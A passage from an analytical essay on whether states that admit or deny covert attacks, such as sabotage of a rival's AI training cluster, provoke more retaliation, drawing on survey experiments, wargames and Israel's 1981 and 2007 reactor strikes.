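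A different weakness is that A can cross this line without attacking anything. Breaking Schelling's other limits takes a physical act, such as crossing a river or firing a gas shell. A president can cross the line of admission by answering a question carelessly, and he might do so months after the damage, when B had already decided to let the attack go. B would then face a new crisis.

Leaders will feel some temptation to admit covert operations. Jessica Weeks, a third reviewer in the roundtable, points out that a democratic leader who acts in secret looks passive to voters who want action, and risks a scandal over bypassing checks and balances if the operation leaks. Carson suggests that a president can ease the first problem by privately briefing hawkish legislators, though more people could then leak the operation.

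Outsiders can also expose an operation without help from the government that ran it. Winter-Levy mentions commercial satellite images, smartphones and private investigators such as Bellingcat, which apparently unmasked the Russian agents who travelled to Britain to poison Sergei Skripal. A leak does not have to count as an admission, and the 1951 report on Soviet pilots did not. But a leak does remove secrecy's protection from public anger, so A would have to rely on the other half of Carson's theory, the signal that it still wants the conflict contained.

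The steps between peace and war may not form a single ladder. Martin Libicki and Olesya Tkacheva have suggested that cyber escalation is more like a lattice, in which some steps are clearly higher than others but many pairs have no agreed order. This is partly because attacks can grow in several directions. According to Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence*, Libicki distinguishes more intense attacks, which strike deeper or last longer, from more extensive ones, which strike new targets. The essay also treats a move from cyber to physical force as a separate threshold.

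The four lines in the table do not produce a single escalation ladder that both governments are sure to agree on. If each line is a yes-or-no question, there are 16 possible kinds of attack and 120 pairs to compare. If both governments think an attack is worse when it is admitted, physical, deadly or on home territory, they should rank 65 of the pairs the same way, because one attack is worse on at least one line and better on none. In the other 55, each attack is worse on at least one line, so the ranking depends on how much weight a government gives to each.

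The announced hack and the denied bombing are one of those 55 pairs. Suppose A hacks the cluster and says so, believing this is the mild option because nobody was hurt. B's leaders care most about the public humiliation. They reply with a secret arson attack on one of A's data centres, which kills a night guard, and they consider this more restrained than the hack because they haven't announced it. A's leaders focus on the death, so each government now believes that it has shown restraint and the other has escalated.

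## Survey experiments on support for retaliation

Survey experiments give some idea of how much people's judgment of an attack depends on deaths, the means used and whether the attacker admits responsibility. In most of these experiments, Americans judge an attack on the United States, so the respondents stand in for the citizens of State B, the target.

### Cyberattacks, deaths and doubt

An early experiment, published in 2017, presented 2,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with a story about a Russian cyberattack on the United States. In some versions the hackers drained savings from American banks. In others they caused meltdowns at nuclear power plants, and Americans died of radiation sickness. The versions also differed in the scale of the harm (hundreds or thousands of victims), how sure American intelligence officials were of Russia's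 involvement ("probably" or "almost certainly"), and whether both political parties accepted their assessment.

Support for air strikes on Russia was about 32 points higher when the cyberattack killed people, a much larger effect than any other detail had. A larger-scale attack added almost 4 points, which could be due to chance. Agreement between the parties added about 6 points to support for air strikes, and about as much to support for sanctions and for a retaliatory cyberattack. The officials' degree of certainty made no detectable difference.

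The figure of 32 points probably overstates the effect of deaths alone, because a nuclear meltdown frightens people in ways that a bank theft doesn't. The result on certainty seems to count against the view that doubt protects an attacker. But the researchers suspected that respondents heard "probably" and "almost certainly" as meaning much the same, and neither phrase leaves much doubt that Russia was responsible. The effect of party agreement suggests that doubt matters more when it comes from a respondent's own politicians. If State A's denial persuaded some of B's politicians, it might protect A more than a gap in the forensic evidence would.

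A second group of studies compares public reactions to hacking and bombing. The main public-opinion evidence for a cyber firebreak comes from Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, who reported in 2019 that Americans were less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a 2023 paper by Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin, notes that nobody is sure why. People have similar psychological responses to cyber and conventional terrorism, so the reason can't simply be that hacking upsets them less. Other surveys the paper cites found that people supported retaliation when a cyberattack caused casualties but preferred restraint after election interference.

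Support for retaliation also depends on who carried out the attack. According to Sukin and Hedgecock, Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found in 2023 that Americans were more likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack by a state or a terrorist organisation than for one by unaffiliated individuals. Leal and Musgrave's explanation is that punishing an organisation may deter it from attacking again. Their result suggests that A would gain something if B's public blamed criminals for the damage. But using a front group is a less reliable way to escape punishment. Scott Williamson found that people supported forceful retaliation against a proxy at least as much as against its state sponsor, although they blamed the sponsor less when it had used a proxy.

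Hedgecock and Sukin tested three explanations of support for retaliation in a single survey experiment. The first is that the means of an attack determine how people respond, so cyberattacks should provoke less support. The second is that only the damage matters. Hedgecock and Sukin proposed the third, covertness, which they defined by the certainty and timing of attribution. Their experiment varied means, effects, certainty and timing. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack, and they found no evidence that only the damage matters. Covertness had the largest effect on the level of support.

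This fits the 2017 experiment's result on scale, where thousands of victims raised support for retaliation little more than hundreds did, but it fits less well with the result on certainty, which made no difference. The experiment compared "probably" with "almost certainly", so it could have missed an effect from a wider range of doubt, or from doubt combined with delay. Timing is a useful addition because an attacker partly controls it. A can't prevent B's investigators from working out who wrecked the cluster, but its silence may make them take weeks, whereas an admission settles the question the same day.

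Covertness in this sense depends on what the victim knows. This definition doesn't settle whether an admission matters once the victim is sure who did it.

### Cadets and the size of the step

A later experiment by the same two researchers found that deniable attacks made West Point cadets more inclined to escalate. The 735 cadets, who were training to become US Army officers, read that an attacker had crossed into Somalia, where a small American force trains local units, and that four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians were casualties. Depending on the version, the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and it used either armed force or a cyberattack. The casualties were the same in every version, so the comparison between cyber and physical attacks is much cleaner than the one between a bank theft and a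 meltdown.

Each cadet then picked one of eight responses. Cadets could choose a physical attack, a cyberattack or sanctions, each aimed at either a state or the insurgents, or they could denounce the attack or do nothing. Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as proportional if it used the same means against the same kind of actor. They counted it as escalation if it moved from cyber to physical means or from a proxy to the state behind it.

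By this measure, 40.7% of the cadets who read about a cyberattack escalated, compared with 5.0% of those who read about a physical attack. The identity of the attacker made a smaller difference, with 27.5% escalating after an attack by insurgents and 13.5% after one by the Iranian army.

Part of this result comes from the list of responses cadets could choose from, as Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge. Cadets who read about a cyberattack by insurgents could escalate in several ways. For cadets who read that the Iranian army attacked with guns, the harshest option was a physical attack on Iran, which only matched what Iran did. These cadets, about a third of the physical-attack group, could not escalate, which lowers the 5.0% figure.

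Sukin and Hedgecock compared the cadets' choices with those expected if cadets had picked from the list at random, to check that the list alone did not explain the results. The table shows this comparison for attacks by the Iran-sponsored group.

| Attack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents | De-escalated | Responded in proportion | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattack, cadets' choices** | 16% | 30% | 54% |
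| **Cyberattack, random choice** | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| **Physical attack, cadets' choices** | 43% | 48% | 9% |
| **Physical attack, random choice** | 57% | 14% | 29% |

If the cadets had chosen at random, escalation would have been 14 points higher after the cyberattack than after the physical attack. The actual gap was 45 points, so their preferences account for most of it.

Random choice is a fairly weak benchmark, though, because it doesn't deal with a second problem, which is that a person may want the same response to different attacks. Suppose a cadet thinks anyone who hurts American soldiers should be bombed. If insurgents shoot the soldiers, bombing the insurgents counts as proportional. If the same insurgents hurt the same soldiers through a cyberattack, bombing the insurgents counts as escalation, even though the cadet's view hasn't changed. Some of the 40.7% therefore reflects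 how low on the ladder the researchers placed a cyberattack, rather than how angry it made anyone.

The cadets' absolute preferences suggest the opposite. When the Iranian army made the attack, 27% wanted a physical attack on Iran, compared with 7% when an Iranian proxy made it, even though 71% of the cadets in the proxy group thought its ties to Iran were strong. When the story named no sponsor, 72% wanted to retaliate against the insurgents and only 8% against the state they suspected of backing them. A cyberattack also reduced support for a physical attack on a state by about 8 points in a statistical model that controlled for the cadets' backgrounds and views.

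The firebreak held only partly. A third of the cadets answered a cyberattack with physical force, while only 12% answered a physical attack with a cyberattack.

Sukin and Hedgecock interpret the cadets' written explanations as following the logic of deterrence, in which a state responds firmly enough to discourage another attack but escalates slowly to avoid a war. Many of the explanations say this. One cadet wanted a cyberattack because doing nothing would invite a repeat and a physical attack might escalate too far. But words formed from "proportion" were the most common, appearing 89 times, while words formed from "deter" appeared 18 times. Many cadets may simply have wanted a response that fitted the offence, which would also explain why they so often chose to retaliate in kind.

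For State A, the main limitation is that the attacker in the story neither admits nor denies anything. Treating proxies and cyber means as sources of deniability is reasonable, but it makes the experiment a test of who attacks and how. If A's own intelligence service hacked B's cluster, only the results on cyber means would apply, and these can't show what further effect an admission would have.

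### Denial against admission

Another set of experiments varies whether the attacker admits responsibility. The *Appendix to Denying the Obvious*, the supplement to a 2024 article on why nominally covert actions avoid escalation, reports three of them. In the first, 954 Americans read that attackers had sunk two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and that independent observers thought the attacking ships looked like Iranian naval vessels. Half of the respondents then read that Iran's foreign minister had claimed responsibility and the other half that he had denied any involvement, with everything else the same.

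Respondents rated their support for or opposition to four American responses: a public condemnation, sanctions, air strikes on an Iranian military base, and an invasion. The researchers combined the four answers into a scale from 0 to 100. Denial lowered the score by 13.7 points. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qatar in place of Iran, and again with Iran but with much stronger evidence against it. In that version, the tankers' crews identified the ships, the American government released satellite images, and foreign intelligence and news investigations pointed to orders from Iran's leaders.

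| Accused country | Respondents | Evidence against it | Support for escalation after a denial, compared with an admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 954 | Ships looked Iranian | 13.7 points lower |
| Qatar | 477 | Ships looked Qatari | 20.4 points lower |
| Iran | 492 | Witnesses, satellite images, intelligence, news investigations | 3.0 points lower |

The first two effects are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The third is close to the smallest effect the sample could detect, and its estimate ranges from 3 to 4 points depending on which other factors the model includes. Giving air strikes and invasion more weight in the scale produced nearly the same results, though the third effect could then well be due to chance. The strength of the evidence varied between experiments and was not randomly assigned within one, so other differences between them might contribute. But the first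 and third experiments used the same country, attack and questions, so the strength of the evidence is the most likely explanation.

The researchers also measured three ways a denial could work. It might make people less sure who was guilty, less worried that a failure to respond would damage America's reputation, or less insulted. Doubt about guilt mattered most, accounting in the first experiment for between a fifth and almost half of the effect, depending on the statistical method. These estimates depend on strong assumptions about what causes what. The printed questionnaire also swaps the labels on the reminders before these later questions, so the group that read the denial appears to see the admission. This is probably a typing error, since the answers on guilt fit the correct order, and it doesn't affect the main result.

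Some of this evidence supports Carson's theory that secrecy shields leaders from hawks. In the first experiment, denial lowered support for escalation by about 13 points among hawkish respondents and 15 among dovish ones, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. A leader who wants to hold back would therefore face somewhat less pressure from the people most likely to push for war.

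But the third experiment raises a problem for the part of Carson's theory about open secrets. If denial works mainly by creating doubt, a denial that nobody believes should have little effect on public opinion, and it had little here. The denial's usefulness to A would then depend on whether B's government released its evidence. Doing so would remove most of the denial's effect on B's citizens, but if the government kept the evidence to itself, the denial could still help B's leaders to do nothing. This agrees with Carson's view that restraint takes cooperation from both sides, though it gives the victim most of the control.

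None of the three experiments included an attacker that stayed silent, as Israel did after al-Kibar. Sukin and Hedgecock suggest that future research compare silence with explicit denial. A denial could make people angrier if they see it as an insulting lie. Silence gives them no claim to disbelieve but leaves the accusation unanswered.

### Whether the results conflict

One study finds that deniable attacks lead to more escalation, and the other finds that denial reduces support for it. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies use "escalation" differently. Sukin and Hedgecock use it to mean a response more severe than the attack, while in the denial experiments it means the total amount of punishment people want.

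Suppose attacks and responses are rated from 1 (a protest) to 10 (an invasion), with an admitted air strike at 8 and a deniable hack at 3. B's citizens want a response of 7 to the air strike and 5 to the hack. The hack is more escalatory by the first definition, because they want a response two steps above the hack but one step below the strike, and less escalatory by the second, because 5 is lower than 7. The findings of both studies could therefore be true of the same people.

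This doesn't remove the whole conflict. The share of cadets who wanted some military response, whether cyber or physical, was no lower after deniable attacks. It was about 10 percentage points higher after an attack by insurgents with no named sponsor than after one by the Iranian army. So the cadets were still willing to use force, but they directed it at the proxy. Respondents in the tanker experiments could only choose measures against the accused country, so some of the support that disappeared after a denial might have gone to another target if they had been offered one.

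If A's own hackers sabotaged B's cluster, B would have no proxy to punish. B's public would face a choice more like the one in the tanker experiments, where denial reduced the wish to retaliate.

If A fears one violent reply, the absolute level of the response matters, and deniable force looks safer. If it fears a long exchange, the size of each step matters too. In the example, a hack at 3 followed by steps of two leads to responses of 5, 7 and 9, and the third is harsher than the response to the admitted air strike. Sukin and Hedgecock expect states to become more cautious as they climb, because each further step has worse consequences, and this may end the exchange early. But their cadets chose only one response, so the experiment didn't test the second or third move.

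### Wargames with professionals

Survey respondents answer alone and usually within minutes. In a wargame, players debate what to do, which is closer to how governments decide, and researchers can listen to their reasons.

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed rebels and supply convoys that Turkey backed in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether the presence of a crew could explain such different responses. He assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each acting as an American planning staff. In the scenario, a fictional country had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was crewed and that all four people on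 board had died.

All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, random assignment would have given the crewed scenario to exactly the three teams that wanted strikes only about once in 35 times. The drone teams joked about sending the enemy a bill, but they worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force. Teams that had lost a crew also talked about reputation and deterrence, but they accepted much more risk, and two of them wanted to send forces into enemy territory to recover the bodies.

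Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers using a similar scenario. On average, they wanted a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the pilot survived. This suggests that putting a person in danger provokes people somewhat, even if no one dies. Players in the games always knew who the attacker was, so the games also show that restraint is possible without deniability.

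An attack on computers in an empty building is like the loss of a drone in that nobody is killed. But one wargame player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", and B's leaders would be unlikely to say that of their most important training cluster. Price alone may not matter much, because the American drone that Iran shot down in 2019 cost $130 million and Trump stressed that nobody had been in it. A cluster that B thinks will decide its future is different from an expensive machine that it can replace. Restraint after attacks on machines may also encourage more of them. Lin-Greenberg reports another wargame in which players who expected little retaliation were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones, and hidden sabotage creates a similar moral hazard.

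*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) studied the attacking side in a larger wargame, with 580 players in 115 teams at universities, military colleges and research centres in several countries between about 2019 and 2021. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and sent in its own forces. In a second, more dangerous scenario, the neighbour invaded and seemed to be considering a nuclear strike.

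Some teams had secret access to the neighbour's nuclear command system, which would probably let them stop the neighbour from launching its weapons for a while. They read in their instructions that this access was relatively covert but that the neighbour might eventually trace it. Some teams learned that the neighbour had the same kind of access to their own system. A team could have both of these conditions, only one, or neither.

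In the second scenario, 82% of the teams that had the access but were not vulnerable used it, as did 92% of the teams that had the access and were vulnerable. Many players said hacking was less escalatory because the other side was less likely to see or trace it. About 30% of the teams without access still included hacking in their plans.

Teams still planned severe attacks despite the belief that hacking was mild. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a campaign to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 planned to use only hacking, 19 planned to combine it with other kinds of attack such as air strikes, and 4 planned to use only other kinds of attack. No team without the access used nuclear weapons, but 21% of the teams that had it and were not vulnerable themselves did.

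Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Players trusted their own access more than the instructions justified, although the instructions described its uncertainties in nearly the same words as the warning other teams received about their own systems. The danger for A is that covert access to B's cluster could make a larger attack look easy. Once the hack had disabled B's defences or delayed its response, A's planners might see a chance to launch air strikes before B repaired the flaw.

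Many players who knew that the neighbour could interfere with their command system, and who could not do the same in return, said that this made them more cautious about using nuclear weapons. But some teams responded by giving lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or by automating retaliation. These teams held back in the immediate crisis but made a later accident more likely.

The wargame did not vary secrecy or denial, so it can't measure how much either emboldened players. The teams also wrote their plans without a live opponent, so nobody on the other side could challenge their view that a covert attack on a nuclear command system would look mild.

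### What the samples leave out

The public opinion experiments rely almost entirely on Americans, and the cadets are more hawkish than American civilians. In the nuclear wargame, 71% of the players were American. If the United States were State A and China State B, these results would mostly describe Americans when the question is how China would respond. The Chinese studies of provocation help a little, but they examine how the public reacts to a government that talks tough, and they do not compare an attacker that admits an act with one that denies it. The American results apply more directly to the reverse case, where China sabotages a cluster in the United States.

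The experiments described imaginary attacks in short, unusually clear stories. In the tanker experiments, the denial was a single sentence, and in the first two the American government had no chance to rebut it. After a real attack, a denial would compete with weeks of leaks and accusations. People who had lost someone, or who feared a war, might also react more strongly than respondents who knew the attack was imaginary.

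Every respondent also knew that an attack had taken place, so the experiments measure only the benefit of denying an attack the public already knows about. If B's citizens never heard of A's sabotage, the effect of hiding it could be much larger than 14 points.

The public doesn't decide whether to retaliate, either. Denial worked on survey respondents mostly by making them doubt who was guilty, and B's leaders might have no such doubt. They may still hold back. Sukin and Hedgecock cite research by Yehonatan Abramson and Gil Baram, which found that states responded to public cyber intrusions in the Gulf in face-saving, de-escalatory ways even when they were highly confident who had attacked them.

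The targets in these stories included banks, nuclear power plants, oil tankers, soldiers and reconnaissance planes. A training cluster differs from all of these because most citizens of B might never have heard of it. Its destruction could therefore anger the public less than the sinking of a tanker, but alarm B's leaders much more. An experiment could test this by describing an attack on a cluster to members of the public and to officials, randomly assigning whether the attacker admits it, denies it or stays silent, and separately varying the number of deaths.

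## Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq (1981) and Syria (2007)

The tanker experiments compared an admission with a denial and kept almost everything else the same. Real attacks always differ in other ways too, but two Israeli air raids come fairly close to that comparison. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and announced it the next day. It bombed one in Syria in 2007 and did not admit it for more than ten years. Neither Iraq nor Syria struck back.

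### Osirak, the announced strike

Iraq bought the Osirak research reactor from France in the 1970s and put it at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. French technicians worked there, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons, sent inspectors. Israel did not trust these safeguards and first tried covert action, which did not stop the project. Reiter (2005) reports in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that Israeli agents damaged the reactor cores with explosives at a French factory in April 1979 and may also have murdered engineers working for Iraq.

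On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger of the two French reactors in about 90 seconds. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer died, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), which reprints an essay from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

Israel had not planned to announce the raid. Its deputy defence minister told an American diplomat that Israel would wait until someone asked about it and then play it down. If Iraq announced it, Prime Minister Menachem Begin would issue a statement. *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facilities* (1981), a State Department situation report from the morning after, relays this conversation and adds that the Iraqi media had not yet reported the raid. People in Baghdad already knew that Israeli aircraft had attacked, but the rumours did not mention damage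 to the reactor.

Israel published a full announcement that same day. Begin's government may therefore have taken only hours to decide to admit the strike, so the admission may not have been a carefully planned signal. Iraqis also learned more from the announcement about what the bombs had hit than about who had attacked.

Israel's ambassador circulated the government's statement at the United Nations in his *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*. The government claimed that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make atomic bombs for use against Israel, and that it would start operating at the beginning of July or September. It argued that Israel had to act before then because bombing a working reactor would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad, and it vowed never to let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against Israelis. JTA's *Israel Raid Becomes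 Tangled in Election Campaign Politics* reported that Begin added at a press conference the next day that Israel would destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it, a public commitment that tied his hands in Fearon's sense.

Israel's public explanation of the 1981 strike also gave critics claims to check, which silence would have avoided. The announcement mentioned July, but Israel's intelligence chief had privately told the Americans that Iraq would load the fuel in September or October. The announcement also attributed to Saddam Hussein a statement that the reactor was aimed at Israel alone. According to a 1981 British letter published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, he did not appear to have made any such statement. Israel also claimed that the raid had hurt no foreign experts, although it had killed a French engineer.

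All 15 members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted on 19 June for Resolution 487 (1981). They strongly condemned the raid, called on Israel to refrain from further attacks or threats of this kind, and held that Iraq was entitled to redress. One delegate also objected to the publicity, accusing Israel of "reveling publicly" in the attack, according to the Council's record of the debate.

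Israel's punishment for the 1981 strike was milder than the condemnation it received. The United States suspended F-16 deliveries to Israel but resumed them within months. According to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021), Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment". The IAEA suspended technical assistance to Israel in September 1981. When its members rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials a year later, the American delegation walked out and stayed away until February 1983.

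The raid probably helped Begin with voters. The opposition Labor Party accused him of timing it for political gain, and his Likud party won the election three weeks later. Taking credit for the raid therefore carried little political risk at home and was weak evidence of resolve. His promise to bomb the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it was better evidence.

### Iraq's secret programme

Iraq's first response was unusually moderate. A CIA assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), describes how Baghdad negotiated directly with Washington and accepted a compromise resolution at the UN. Saddam then lost much of the credit by appealing for international help to give the Arabs nuclear weapons to deter Israel. The CIA thought the appeal made Iraq's Western suppliers more aware of the risk of selling it nuclear technology.

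In September 1981 Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him privately that Iraq needed something to deter Israeli aggression. According to Reiter, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because Jafar argued that it could learn to deceive the inspectors from inside. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their buildings.

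This worked for a while. In 1983 the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq. It judged that the raid had been a significant setback, that Iraq's long-term ambitions were probably unchanged, and that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy.

Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends partly on how much plutonium Osirak could have produced. Estimates vary widely. A bomb of the most advanced design needs about 5 kilograms.

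| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to produce 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 1¼ years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

Even on the higher estimates, Iraq would have had to cheat undetected. Reiter notes that diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have required some 1,200 movements of radioactive uranium rods in a building where French technicians worked every day. If they had noticed, France could have stopped supplying fuel.

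Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid the best one. Tamsett argues that the loss of Osirak forced Iraq to enrich uranium, a much harder route to a bomb, and that Iraq had no bomb by 1991. Reiter answers that Tamsett overestimated the reactor's output, and that Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Iraq also hadn't solved several weapon design problems that it would have faced on either route.

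Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found evidence for parts of both arguments. The raid made Iraq take a slower technical route, but it also led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, and a decade later the country was on the threshold of being able to make a bomb.

Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter disagree about what Iraq was doing before the raid. Reiter accepts that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. He relies on the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, though he notes that several others have attacked Hamza's reliability. Braut-Hegghammer interviewed scientists from the programme and called the effort before the raid "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in Fields, 2025, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*). So the raid either started the secret programme or greatly enlarged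 it.

Either way, the announcement probably did little to cause this. Saddam wanted a deterrent because Israel had bombed the reactor, and he would have known Israel was responsible even if Begin had not taken credit. But Begin's promise may have influenced how Iraq pursued the programme. He had warned Iraq against rebuilding the reactor, which satellites could have detected, and Iraq moved its weapons work to places where Israel could not easily find it.

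### Al-Kibar, the unclaimed strike

In March 2007 agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, copied photographs from the computer of Syria's atomic energy chief while he was visiting Vienna. The photographs showed a nearly finished plutonium reactor of North Korean design at al-Kibar, a remote desert site. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) uses interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials to reconstruct what happened next.

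Prime Minister Ehud Olmert first asked the United States to bomb the reactor, arguing that an American strike would also discourage Iran. George W. Bush declined. His intelligence chiefs were sure it was a reactor but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant to extract the plutonium. Bush proposed to send Syria an ultimatum instead. Olmert feared that President Bashar al-Assad would stall until the reactor was running and too dangerous to bomb.

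Israel then planned its own strike in a way meant to make retaliation less likely. Assad had broken his obligations to the IAEA by hiding the reactor, so he had his own reasons to keep the matter quiet. Psychologists who had profiled him for the Israeli military advised against cornering him by claiming credit in public. Silence would leave him what Israeli security officials called a "zone of denial". The army, the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry all favoured a strike that would attract little attention.

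Eight aircraft dropped 17 tons of explosives on the reactor shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007. At least ten workers died, and perhaps as many as 36. Israel said nothing. The first report came from Syria's state news agency, which announced that air defences had driven off Israeli planes and that the planes had dropped some ammunition in deserted areas without doing any damage. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that the Israelis had bombed an unused military building and that Syria reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb".

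Syria named Israel as the attacker on the first day. By staying silent, Israel helped Syria hide the reactor and the humiliation of losing it. In Carson's Cold War cases, by contrast, a rival helped hide the intervener's role.

To keep the 2007 strike secret, Israel censored its press and asked Egypt and Jordan not to comment. In Washington, Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's part in building the reactor, but Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, who was negotiating with North Korea, persuaded Bush to keep quiet. Syria cleared the site before it let IAEA inspectors visit for a single day in June 2008. The inspectors still found particles of man-made uranium, and the agency later concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

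In Makovsky's account, the closest Israel came to sending Assad a private message was through Turkey. On 23 October 2007 Olmert explained the attack to the Turkish prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and asked him to find out whether Assad would restart peace negotiations. Assad agreed, and indirect talks began in February 2008. Israelis say the two sides never discussed the strike. Olmert was in effect offering reassurance, since a government planning more attacks would have had less reason to propose talks, but Assad had to infer this.

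As the danger of retaliation faded, Olmert let the Americans tell Congress about the strike, and US intelligence officials did so in April 2008. Israel still did not acknowledge it.

### The admission in 2018

Israel's military confirmed its 2007 strike in Syria on 21 March 2018. Its chief of staff, Gadi Eisenkot, said the message of that strike and of the 1981 Osirak raid was that Israel would not accept the construction of anything that could threaten its existence, and that this would be its message to enemies in future. Defence Minister Avigdor Lieberman wanted "everyone in the Middle East" to take note, according to AFP's *Israel defence minister says 2007 Syria strike message to enemies* (2018). WGBH's *Israel Acknowledges Having Bombed a Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor in 2007* (2018) reported that Intelligence Minister Yisrael Katz named Iran. The United States was then debating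 whether to stay in the nuclear deal with Iran, and Netanyahu had spent months demanding tougher action against Tehran.

Eisenkot's account oversimplifies. Any message the strike sent in 2007 reached only Syria's leaders, the governments Israel briefed, and anyone else who worked out what had happened. Olmert had argued for an American strike partly because it would also warn Iran, but he gave up the public warning when Israel acted alone. His successors tried to send that warning in 2018.

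By the time Israel admitted bombing al-Kibar, the admission was worth less as a deterrent signal. Iran's government had presumably known for years who had bombed the reactor and why. Syria was in a civil war and in no condition to retaliate, so the admission carried little risk and was poor evidence of resolve. It did give Israeli leaders a precedent they could cite openly.

Israel has also stated a demand before an attack and then said nothing about the attack itself. The Forward's *Israeli Silence on Syria Is Strategic*, a Reuters report from 2013, describes how Israeli officials warned for months that they would not let Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia backed by Iran, acquire Syrian chemical weapons or advanced Russian missiles. The warnings became especially frequent just before an air strike in Syria and died out once news of it emerged. A rival could easily connect the two. This partly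 answers the objection that a state can't use hidden force to make a demand. Olmert could not have given such a warning in 2007 without telling Assad that Israel had found the reactor.

Israel also made a habit of unclaimed strikes. Al-Monitor's *Israel Loses Allies* (2013) calls them "almost a routine occurrence" and criticizes American officials for repeatedly revealing who was responsible. The pattern fits Carson's worry about moral hazard, though Syria's civil war had also given Israel new targets and a weaker opponent.

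### The two strikes compared

| | Osirak, 1981 (announced) | Al-Kibar, 2007 (not claimed) |
|---|---|---|
| **Message sent** | A public pledge to stop enemies developing such weapons, and to bomb the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it | Nothing in public until 2018 |
| **Audience reached** | Iraq, Israeli voters and the rest of the world | Syria's leaders and a few friendly governments, then a wider public from April 2008 |
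| **Military retaliation** | None | None |
| **Diplomatic cost** | Unanimous UN condemnation, a pause in F-16 deliveries and loss of IAEA assistance | Almost no criticism |
| **Effect on the programme** | Reactor destroyed, followed by a much larger secret programme | Reactor destroyed, with no comparable expansion known |

The cases differ most clearly in the diplomatic reaction. The Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* contrasts the outcry of 1981 with the near-total lack of criticism in 2007, and suggests that governments may have held back because they knew so little. Israel's silence surely helped, but the reactors' status also differed. Osirak was declared and under international inspection, so Iraq could present itself as the victim of an attack on a lawful project. Saddam and his officials even thought the raid had done them some good by winning Iraq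 sympathy. Syria could not have complained to the UN about the loss of its reactor without admitting that it had one.

In a crisis over AI, the effect of A's silence would depend largely on whether State B's cluster was more like Iraq's reactor or Syria's. If B had built it in secret or in breach of an agreement, B's leaders might welcome A's silence, as Assad did. If the cluster was a famous national project, silence would hide much less, and B could win sympathy by accusing A.

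The strikes' effects on the two programmes are even harder to attribute to secrecy. Iraq had oil money and thousands of scientists, while Syria had relied on North Korean help and fell into civil war less than four years after the strike. Less is also known about what Syria did afterwards, because inspectors visited for only one day. In Iraq, inspectors and defectors exposed the secret programme after the 1991 war.

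### Whether silence kept Syria from retaliating

Makovsky reports that Israeli officials thought Syria's restraint confirmed their psychologists' advice. The Iraqi case gives some reason to doubt this, because Iraq also held back, even though Israel had publicly announced that attack.

Suppose one analyst thinks that admission matters a great deal, and expects a target to hold back 90% of the time after a silent strike but only 40% of the time after an admitted one. Another thinks it hardly matters and expects 90% and 85%. Syria's restraint after a silent strike fits both views equally well, so it doesn't help choose between them. Iraq's restraint after an admitted strike fits the second view better. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely would now give the second a 68% chance of being right.

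Even that shift depends on Iraq having been free to retaliate, and in June 1981 it was nine months into a war with Iran. If the war made restraint 95% likely whether or not Israel acknowledged the strike, Iraq's behaviour would not be evidence about the effect of acknowledgement either.

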